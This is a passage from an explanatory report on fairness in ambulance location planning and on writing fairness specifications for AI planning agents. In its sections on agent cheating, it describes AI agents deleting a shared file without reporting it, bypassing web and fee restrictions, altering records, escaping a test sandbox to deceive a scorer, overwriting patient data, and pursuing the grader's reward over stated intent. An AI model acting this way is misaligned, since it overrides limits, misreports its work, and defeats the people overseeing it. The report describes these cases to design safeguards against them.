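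Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but puts only revenue and engagement in the objective. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their calculation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell for every pair of attributes they tried.

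The same thing can happen with ambulance plans. Suppose an agent's objective is the mean wait in City and Town, while the county wants a low Kolm-Pollak score with $\kappa = 0.1$, the earlier measure that gives long waits extra weight. A new plan, P5, removes the last ambulance near Village so that help reaches Town one minute sooner than under P1. Lower values are better in both columns on the right.

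| Plan | City, Town, Village | Agent's objective (mean wait in City and Town) | County's real aim (Kolm-Pollak score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 10, 12, 12 min | 10.3 min | 10.4 min |
| P2 | 6, 11, 18 min | 6.8 min | 7.9 min |
| P1 | 5, 8, 25 min | 5.5 min | 8.2 min |
| P5 | 5, 7, 45 min | 5.3 min | 18.1 min |

Moving from P3 to P2 improves both the objective and the score the county cares about, so a county that watched only the early steps would think its agent was working well. The last step improves the objective by about 9 seconds but worsens the county's score, more than doubling it.

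### How closely the theorem fits rural coverage

A coverage objective still counts Village's calls, but it omits how long callers there wait beyond the 9-minute limit, so that wait can grow without affecting the objective. Ambulances are also a shared resource, as the theorem requires.

Other assumptions of the theorem fit maximal covering less well. The theorem assumes an objective that rises with every small improvement in the attributes it includes, but coverage goes up in steps. A county also can't shift a hundredth of a station from Village to City. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that rural places must lose out under maximal covering. The evidence for that comes from calculations on real maps, such as Chanta's for Hanover County.

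A solver and an agent differ most in $b_k$, the lowest possible value. A solver that can choose only among P1 to P4 can't make Village wait more than 25 minutes. An agent that also controls shifts, dispatch rules and agreements with neighboring services has many more ways to improve City's service by worsening Village's, so Village could wait longer than that. A coverage floor raises $b_k$ again. If something outside the agent's control enforces a 20-minute limit, Village can't wait more than 20 minutes.

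Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined ways to avoid the loss. The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, but somebody would have to know what those attributes are. Or the person could replace the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they take. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't change the world too much between reviews, and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change its objective. In the table, a county that reviewed the objective at P2 could add Village's wait before the agent moved on.

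The robot in the model raises its score by actually improving response times, which is an optimistic assumption. City and Town get faster ambulances, even though Village loses its own. An agent that edits the recorded response times can raise its score without helping anybody.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the company calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

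*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more results from the scenarios, which come from 11 environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models may be due to chance, but the difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large to be.

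One scenario is close to the problem of Village. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The task measured free space but not the other team's needs.

Agents have also tried to get around restrictions outside such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. The company's model, Claude, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world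 impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The cases involving the fee and the fetching tool are the most relevant to coverage floors. An agent, unlike a solver, can treat a limit as an obstacle to its goal. These cases show that an agent sometimes works around the limit instead of stopping, but a collection of incidents can't show how often this happens.

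Other incidents more closely match the ways of getting P1 accepted. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and it classes 87 of the reports as faking a measurement and 45 as tampering with a test. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model categorized them, and the total number of tasks agents performed is unknown, so the reports are useful mainly as examples.

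Several agents together could be harder to supervise than one. Faisal also describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A county that uses one agent to check another's plan can't assume the two will stay independent.

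Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI uses another AI model to read the full record of each run and detect cheating. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

No agent in these tests had a fairness term in its objective. The tests measured cheating on programming, security and office tasks, where the honest solution may be hard to find. An agent placing ambulances might cheat less often, because it can always return an honest plan, or more often, because redrawing a zone is easier to justify than deleting a colleague's file.

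### Following the instructions or following the score

Cheating rates don't reveal what an agent responds to. An agent that serves Village because the county asked behaves exactly like one that serves it because the scoring program checks Village, until the program stops checking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

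They changed that belief directly by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

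| Version of the model | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion, leadership values honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership values completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The versions came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Early in the run, the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the model broke its promise, but late in the run it multiplied them by almost 70.

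The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as it did afterward. So learning that the leadership wanted honesty made almost no difference as long as the grader still rewarded completion. A county that tells an agent to look after Village but scores it only on coverage would be in the same position as that leadership.

The researchers found the same tendency in choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the course of training, the model increasingly preferred the grader's style to that of users or the leadership, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents instead described users and the leadership as preferring different styles, the model's preference between them changed little. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather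 than to authority in general.

These versions had no safety training, so they are not the models the public uses, and the size of the effect varied between tasks. The result still identifies a risk that a low cheating rate can hide, because a model that follows its grader will behave well for as long as the grader checks the right things.

A reward-seeking agent is likely to respond more to a fairness term in its score than to a sentence about fairness in its instructions. But it would also exploit any loophole in the formula, including all the ways of gaming maximin, floors and the Gini coefficient described earlier.

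### Where a formula can enter an AI system

In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) propose welfare functions as a general way to build fairness into AI. Their main example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgage applications. They distinguish two places to put the welfare function, and the choice determines how much freedom the AI system has.

In what they call post-processing, a trained model only makes predictions, such as the probability that each applicant will repay. An ordinary solver then chooses the loans that maximize the welfare function. For ambulances, a model would forecast calls and driving times, and a location solver would pick the stations. The AI system can still distort the plan through a bad forecast, but it can't change the rule that turns forecasts into plans.

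In what they call in-processing, the welfare function becomes part of the training objective. If $\mathcal{L}(h)$ measures the errors of a model $h$, and $W(h)$ is the welfare that results from its decisions, training looks for the model that achieves

$$\text{minimize } \mathcal{L}(h) - \lambda\, W(h)$$

The model then makes decisions that already take welfare into account. But this adds another weight, λ, which has the drawbacks of the penalty weights discussed earlier. Chen and Hooker note that fairness is harder to define and achieve in reinforcement learning, because each decision affects later ones. They cite work that replaces the usual reward with a welfare function of the rewards that different parties receive.

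An agent can also write the formula itself from an instruction in ordinary language. Even an honest agent has to make choices the instruction leaves open. "Treat everyone equally" could mean counting every call equally in the average wait, which leads to P1; counting every place equally, which leads to P3; or making everyone wait the same time, which leads to P4. All three readings are reasonable, and a county that saw only the finished plan might never learn that its agent had chosen among them.

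A neutral-looking score can also hide an agent's choices of this kind. If an agent wrote and then optimized a Gini score like the one described earlier for pandemic policies, the person reviewing the plan could see an excellent equity result even though hardly anyone had gained.

### Maximin over groups of users

Developers face a version of the station problem when they train a language model on people's preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons gives each group influence in proportion to the number of comparisons it supplied, much as maximal covering weights each area by its number of calls.

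Maximin offers an alternative. The developer fits a separate reward model, $r_g$, for each group of users $g$, and trains the language model $\pi$ to raise the average score of whichever group is worst served:

$$\text{maximize over } \pi: \quad \min_g \; E_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r_g(y)\,]$$

where $y$ is an answer produced by the language model. Suppose 95% of users prefer short answers, 5% prefer detailed ones, and the model can't tell them apart. Training on the average leads to short answers every time, which satisfies 95% of users. With one point for each preferred answer, maximin leads to short answers half the time and detailed ones the other half. That satisfies half of each group, and therefore only half of all users.

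An AI agent can often avoid this loss, which is the main difference from ambulances. An ambulance in City can't also be in Village, but a language model can ask users which kind of answer they want and satisfy both groups. Maximin is most relevant when the system has to give everyone the same answer, such as one summary for a whole town, or when it can't tell who is asking.

The old difficulties of maximin also return. A common reward model predicts that a user will prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

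$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_g(y) - r_g(y'))}}$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score in one group changes none of them, but it can change which group appears worst off. The developer therefore has to set a common zero, for instance by giving a standard reference answer a score of zero in every group. Maximin then protects the group that gains least over the reference answer, which may not be the group that people would call disadvantaged. The developer also has to choose a common unit, because a group with very consistent preferences will tend to have larger differences in score.

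Reward models for small groups also contain more errors, because they are trained on few comparisons, and maximin trains the language model on those scores whenever such a group has the lowest score. A group whose members disagree can keep the minimum low whatever the model does, as the remote cabin did. The developer also chooses the groups, and merging a badly served group with a larger one hides how badly it is served, just as merging Village with Town does.

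### Whether plain language could replace the formula

The best argument against writing formulas so carefully is that a capable model may not need one. Every formula in the location literature has some absurd consequence, such as the Gini coefficient's preference for P4, that an ordinary person would notice at once. A model that understands the request "get help to people quickly, but don't abandon the remote places" might notice it too. It could reject P4 without a rule against dominated plans, and recognize that merging two zones doesn't help Village. In its Model Spec of October 2026, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI expects them to work out what people intend in this way. A request in ordinary language also contains no exact threshold for an agent to exploit.

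Some of the evidence supports this view. Agents based on the best models rarely cheat in Gray Swan's tests, and plain instructions do change behavior. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 runs audited. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs at first, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%.

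The same experiment is also evidence against relying on instructions alone. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more than before. Cheating shifted from web searches, which the prompt had named, toward probing the computers that ran the test. In the original condition, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. That gap of about 15 percentage points is much larger than the 6 points that English inspectors attributed to altered response times.

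These tasks are a hard test for the optimistic view because the model has to break into a system but is forbidden to do it in certain ways. A county's instructions would be more consistent. Højmark and colleagues found a more serious problem. Their model often correctly identified what its developers wanted but did what it expected the grader to reward. Better language understanding doesn't help if the agent already understands the request but pursues the score instead.

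Plain language also can't settle disagreements between people. Residents of City and Village may both ask for a fair service, but those in City may mean equal value for each call, while those in Village mean equal response times. A very capable agent could describe that conflict accurately, but if it then picked a plan, it would be making the political choice that Savas thought belonged to elected officials. Writing down a floor of 20 minutes at least makes that choice visible.

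The optimistic view is therefore most convincing for gaps and absurdities in a formula, where nearly everyone would agree on what the county meant. It is much less convincing about how much of City's service to give up for Village, and about whether an agent will act on an intention that its score doesn't reflect.

### What evidence would decide

A direct experiment would give agents the files of an invented county, including its zones, driving speeds and a checking program they can edit. Some agents would get only a plain request to serve remote places properly, some only a formula, and some both. A separate program that the agents can't access would then calculate how long Village really waits under each plan.

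The researchers would also have to vary what the agents believe about their score, and telling them in the prompt isn't enough. Højmark and colleagues recorded models that recognized such a statement as a test and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted to see, so the team changed the models' beliefs through training. If agents given the plain request provided Village with equally good service whether or not they believed the scorer checked for it, and did no worse than agents given a formula, the case for writing formulas would be much weaker. If they switched from P2 to P1 when they believed the scorer counted only coverage, a plain request would not be enough.

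A second experiment could test whether agents understand what people mean by fairness. Several county boards would describe their priorities in ordinary words and then choose between plans for twenty or thirty invented districts. An agent that had seen only the description would try to predict the choices. Researchers could compare its accuracy with that of a welfare function whose α they had fitted to a few of the same choices. Rewording the description without changing its meaning would show how much the agent's plans depend on phrasing.

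Both experiments need many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent tampers with the files less than 1% of the time, researchers need about 300 runs with no tampering. Such low rates matter because an agent may make the same kind of decision often. If Gray Swan's lowest rate of 0.8% applied to ambulance planning, a county that asked for a new plan every day would get about three dishonest ones a year.

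## Writing a fairness specification for an AI agent

Suppose the county asks an AI agent to redeploy the ambulances that serve City, Town and Village. The agent may run code and edit the planning files, and it can choose from four plans, P1 to P4. The county first tells the agent to maximize the number of calls reached within 9 minutes. The agent returns P1, under which ambulances reach 95 of 100 calls in time but callers in Village wait 25 minutes.

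Chen and Hooker recommend that the designer of a fair optimizer first settle the task, the people affected, the goals and the constraints, and then define the measure of benefit and the welfare function. The county can roughly follow that order, but it also has to protect its data from the agent.

### Rewriting the instruction

The county first defines the outcome as the minutes from when the call connects until a vehicle that can carry the patient arrives. It also defines the people it is comparing as callers, who all count equally wherever they live. For now, the agent minimizes their mean wait, and it still chooses P1. The change is worth making anyway, because shortening Village's wait did not count under the 9-minute limit.

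Next, the county gives the agent read-only copies of the zone list, the call records, the driving times and the clock rules. A separate program, which the agent can't edit, calculates the waits. The agent may propose a correction, for example to a driving speed, but it has no effect until a named planner approves it. These protections don't change the plan, which is still P1. Without them, though, the agent could easily defeat the next addition by merging Town and Village, which would let P1 pass a 20-minute floor. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for language models that repair optimization programs. A repair may change only listed items, and an automatic check confirms that the definitions of the requirements haven't changed.

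The third addition is the 20-minute floor, which the county checks in two ways. The planned wait in every zone must be at most 20 minutes, and in a simulation of the whole district, no more than 2 of every 100 calls may take longer than 20 minutes to reach. P1 fails both checks because Village has a planned wait of 25 minutes and 5 of every 100 simulated calls exceed the limit. Of the remaining plans, P2 has the lowest mean wait, so the agent now chooses P2.

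Each check covers a weakness of the other. A hamlet that makes one call in a thousand could wait an hour without failing the check on calls, but it would fail the check on zones. Merging zones can make the check on zones miss a long wait, but it doesn't change how many calls are late. The allowance of 2 calls exists because ambulances are sometimes out. In the earlier test, Village's own ambulance was out 30% of the time and the next one took 21 minutes, so P2 had 1.5 late calls in every 100.

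The fourth addition is a better objective for choosing among the plans that meet the floor. Suppose the agent finds a variant of P2 that reaches City 12 seconds sooner but lets Village's wait rise from 18 minutes to 20. The mean wait falls from 7.35 minutes to 7.29, so an agent minimizing the mean would accept the variant. The county therefore uses the welfare function with α = 2 and zero benefit at 30 minutes, which rejects it. With $t_i$ for the planned wait in zone $i$ and $\ell_i$ for the share of its simulated calls that wait more than 20 minutes, the problem is

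$$\text{minimize } \sum_i \frac{h_i}{30 - t_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \le 20 \ \text{ for every zone } i, \quad \sum_i h_i \ell_i \le 0.02 \sum_i h_i$$

This objective, like the mean plus a Gini penalty with a safe weight, never prefers a dominated plan. The floor keeps every zone's benefit at 10 minutes or more, which prevents the breakdown that occurs when a benefit reaches zero. If the county exempts a place such as the remote cabin, it has to leave that place out of the sum and give it a separate limit, such as its present wait.

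Finally, the county ranks its demands. The rules about records come first, then the floor, then the objective. The agent may not miss the floor to improve the objective, and it may not alter a record for any reason. If two plans tie, the agent picks the one that moves fewer ambulances.

At α = 2, P2 scores best even without the floor. But if Village's calls fell from 5 to 2 while City's and Town's stayed the same, P1 would score best again, and the floor would keep the agent from switching back to it.

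A test in Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, shows why records should come first. They told an agent to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria for a drug trial, and to invite at least 50 a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just over the limit of 10. One model called these results data entry errors, without any evidence, and overwrote all 25 records. It could not meet both requirements, and its instructions did not rank them.

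| Instruction added | Plan chosen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize calls reached within 9 minutes | P1 | Evidence: the model neglected rural zones in Hanover County |
| Minimize minutes per caller instead | P1 | Evidence: the choice of outcome changed expected survival in Edmonton |
| Fix the zones, records and clock rules | P1 | Evidence: ambulance staff and AI agents have both altered records |
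| Apply a 20-minute floor to zones and calls | P2 | Evidence from location models for the floor; the double check is inferred |
| Use α = 2 above the floor | P2 | Mathematical proof that it never prefers a dominated plan; the value of α is a political choice |
| Put records first, then the floor, then the objective | P2 | Inferred |

The specification as a whole is also an inference, because its floor and objective come mostly from studies in which an ordinary solver applied the rules, and AI agents may behave differently.

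### When no plan meets the floor

Suppose the board later promises City an ambulance within 8 minutes and lowers the limit for every zone to 16 minutes. P1 and P2 meet the 8-minute limit in City but exceed 16 minutes in Village. P3 and P4 meet the 16-minute limit in every zone but take more than 8 minutes to reach City. A solver would report that the problem is infeasible and stop, but an agent can keep going, and the easiest way to get a result is to loosen one of the limits.

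Some tools encourage this. *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes an optimization program and, if the solver finds no feasible plan, revises the program and tries again. Xie points out that this helps when the program contains a mistake but not when the user's own demands conflict. In that case, the system should tell the user and stop.

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested how well 22 language models repaired faulty supply-chain plans when they were free to relax or drop constraints. On average, the models made only 27.6% of the infeasible plans feasible, and about one in four feasible repairs made no operational sense. Relaxing a capacity limit, for example, can produce a plan in which a warehouse orders ten times what it can handle. A correct repair always existed because the researchers had planted the faults, but when two promises conflict,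 the only option may be to choose which one to break.

The county therefore gives the agent a procedure for infeasible floors:

1. Check the program for mistakes and correct them, but leave every limit as it is.
2. Find the smallest set of limits that conflict.
3. Report the conflict and the cheapest ways to resolve it, with the effect of each on every place.
4. Leave the present plan running until the board decides.

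The standard method for the second step is to find an irreducible infeasible subset, which *OptiChat* (2025) defines as a set of constraints that can't all be met together, but can be if any one of them is dropped. Here the subset is City's 8-minute limit and Village's 16-minute limit. Town's limit is not part of the conflict, so the board doesn't need to discuss it.

Raising Village's limit by 2 minutes, to 18, would allow P2, and raising City's limit by 2 minutes, to 10, would allow P3. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most existing methods make the smallest change that restores feasibility and often overlook what the user prefers. Here the two changes are the same size, so that rule can't choose between them, but their effects differ. P3 adds 305 minutes of waiting per 100 calls compared with P2, nearly all of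 it in City, while Village gets help 6 minutes sooner. The agent should present both options, along with the cost of another ambulance, and let the board choose.

Some models won't report a conflict unless they are told to. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks and recorded what they did when a user's requirements couldn't all be met. Most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

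The county can test its agent before relying on it by setting an 11-minute floor, which none of the four plans meets. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, if a task is impossible, any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. The agent fails the test if it returns a plan and says the plan meets the floor.

### Constraint, penalty or written principle

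The county could express its concern for Village as a hard constraint, a penalty or a written principle.

| Form | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | No zone waits more than 20 minutes. | No plan qualifies, or a plan meets the limit only on paper. |
| Penalty | Subtract 2 covered calls for each minute over 20. | The weight is too low, so P1 still wins. |
| Written principle | Don't abandon the remote places. | The agent decides what counts as abandoning them. |

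A hard constraint applies only to the numbers in the model. Ramirez and colleagues favor constraints for non-negotiable requirements, but concede that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. Similarly, an ambulance that should reach Village in 18 minutes may take 22 in snow, so the county has to check actual arrival times against the floor after the plan starts.

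Fairness constraints can be simple, however. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2025), in *A Parametric, second-order cone representable model of fairness for decision-making problems*, express a general fairness requirement as one adjustable constraint, which planners can add to an existing model without making it harder to solve. They demonstrate it on the operation of a damaged power network.

Finding the right weight for a penalty can take many attempts. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. It took seven full training runs to find a weight that met this requirement without overshooting it by more than one percentage point. For a small station model, each attempt takes only seconds. The bigger risk, as noted earlier, is that someone quietly lowers the weight.

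A written principle covers situations that nobody foresaw, but the agent has to interpret it. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to imagine being one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure. Some questions asked whether the model found its share acceptable, and others whether it would swap with another pirate. In the reasoning of three models, the wording of the question usually influenced the standard of fairness more than the division did. When the models could see everyone's share, they checked for a proportional share or for envy if asked about acceptability, but considered their own gain if asked about swapping. An agent might likewise apply one idea of fairness when choosing stations and another when explaining its choice to the board.

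Naming the standard doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers told models to divide goods so that everyone benefited equally. Only GPT-4o gave such a division as its most frequent answer, and on only one problem. The models were better at finding the division with the highest total benefit. Newer models may well do better.

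An AI agent can also break a written principle when it is under pressure to meet a target. Li and colleagues tested 12 models in 40 situations where breaking a written rule would help the agent reach a target. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of runs.

The floor therefore works best as a hard constraint, because the county can state it as a number of minutes and check it. The welfare function is suited to choosing among the plans that meet the floor, where some trade-off is unavoidable. The county should still include the written principle, but only as a reason for the agent to stop and ask. If the agent finds a plan that satisfies every formula but still seems to abandon someone, it should report this rather than invent a rule.

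### How often the translation goes wrong

The county will probably leave it to the agent to turn these sentences into a program. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, tested three recent models on this task. On nine public collections of optimization problems, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got between 60% and 99% of the answers right. On the institute's own collection of 131 problems, most of them written by experts, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44%. On the hardest 93, they scored 34% and 33%, but the institute had selected these because at least one of three earlier models got them wrong.

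The collection includes three problems about locating facilities or covering an area, and all three earlier models solved two of them. Station planning may therefore be easier than the average problem, but three examples are too few to be sure, and a county's instructions may be less clear than a test problem.

Most errors don't produce a warning. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 21% to 31% of failures are pure coding errors, which an error message can reveal. In the rest, the program runs normally but solves the wrong problem. In an extreme case the survey cites, programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, produced a feasible answer 91.1% of the time but formulated the problem correctly only 0.5% of the time.

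*OptArgus* (2026) lists many ways to mistranslate a constraint, including reversing an inequality and misreading words such as "every." If the agent reversed the 20-minute floor, the wait in every zone would have to be at least 20 minutes. None of the four plans meets that condition, so the solver would find no plan and the mistake would be obvious. If the agent instead applied the floor to the average zone, P1 would pass at 12.7 minutes. *SemOPT* (2026) calls this second kind of mistake a semantic error, because the program runs but doesn't match what the user meant.

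The county might not notice the misread floor even if it knew the right answer, because with α = 2 the program would still return P2, which has the best score with or without a floor. The error would matter only later, for example if Village's calls fell.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, therefore checked more than the final answer. They had language models of six sizes write both the mathematics and the code for 3,034 problems, then used a logic solver to search for any decision that one version allowed and the other did not. The two versions matched in only 43.2% of outputs, and only 25.2% both matched and gave the correct answer. Automatic repair raised these figures to 88.2% and 40.2%. The second figure stayed much lower because mathematics and code can agree and still be wrong. For example, both might wrongly apply the floor to the average zone, so someone also has to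 compare them with the county's own words.

A simpler test is to change a limit and see whether the plan changes. If the county tightens the floor from 20 minutes to 17, the agent's program should switch from P2 to P3. The program with the misread floor would keep P2, because P2's average wait across zones is 11.7 minutes, which is still under the limit. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that a method based on such tests raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% for one Claude Opus model, so it catches some errors but far from all. The tester must also know which number in the program is the limit, as *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out. The county can make the limit easy to find by storing it under a clear name in a settings file that the program must read.

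Clients in real projects rarely state everything at the start. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, along with a simulated client who could answer questions. The best model delivered a feasible plan in 88% of runs and the worst in 45%. Feasible plans were on average about as good as the experts' plans. The models asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code, although some of the later questions were more likely to resolve a problem than earlier ones. The county could therefore require the agent to ask more questions after producing a first plan, when a surprising result may reveal a misunderstanding.

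### Accepting the plan

Before putting P2 into operation, the board should receive a short checklist with every entry filled in.

| Check | Entry for P2 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the efficiency-only plan | P1 reaches 95 calls within 9 minutes, with a mean wait of 6.45 minutes. P2 reaches 80, with a mean of 7.35. |
| Who gains and who loses | Village's 5 callers get help 7 minutes sooner. City's 80 wait 1 minute longer and Town's 15 wait 3 minutes longer. |
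| Sensitivity to the floor and α | At α = 2, P2 stays best for any floor of 18 minutes or more. With the 20-minute floor, it stays best for any α from 0 to 5.9. |
| Measures withheld from the agent | An auditor compares the waits with vehicle positions and checks the longest waits in each inhabited square kilometer. |
| Date for review | Six months after the start, or sooner if any zone's calls change by a quarter. |

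The sensitivity entry shows that the choice is sensitive to the floor but not to α. With the 20-minute floor, even moving the zero point from 30 minutes to 60 no longer switches the choice to P1. A 17-minute floor, however, switches it to P3, which slows City's response by 4 minutes, so the board should debate the floor rather than α.

The first three checks are ordinary practice in location studies. The recommendation to withhold some measures from the agent is inferred from the experiments in which a model did what it expected its grader to reward. The agent shouldn't see the auditor's results or receive a score based on them, because it could then start working toward those measures too. If the board wants to use one of them as a target, the auditor needs to replace it with a new one.

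The review date is also an inference, based on how quickly a good specification can go out of date. New houses in Village, a closed road or a hospital that moves its emergency department can change which plan is best. At each review, the county should run the efficiency-only plan again on the new data, so that the board can see how much efficiency the floor now gives up and who is worse off because of it.
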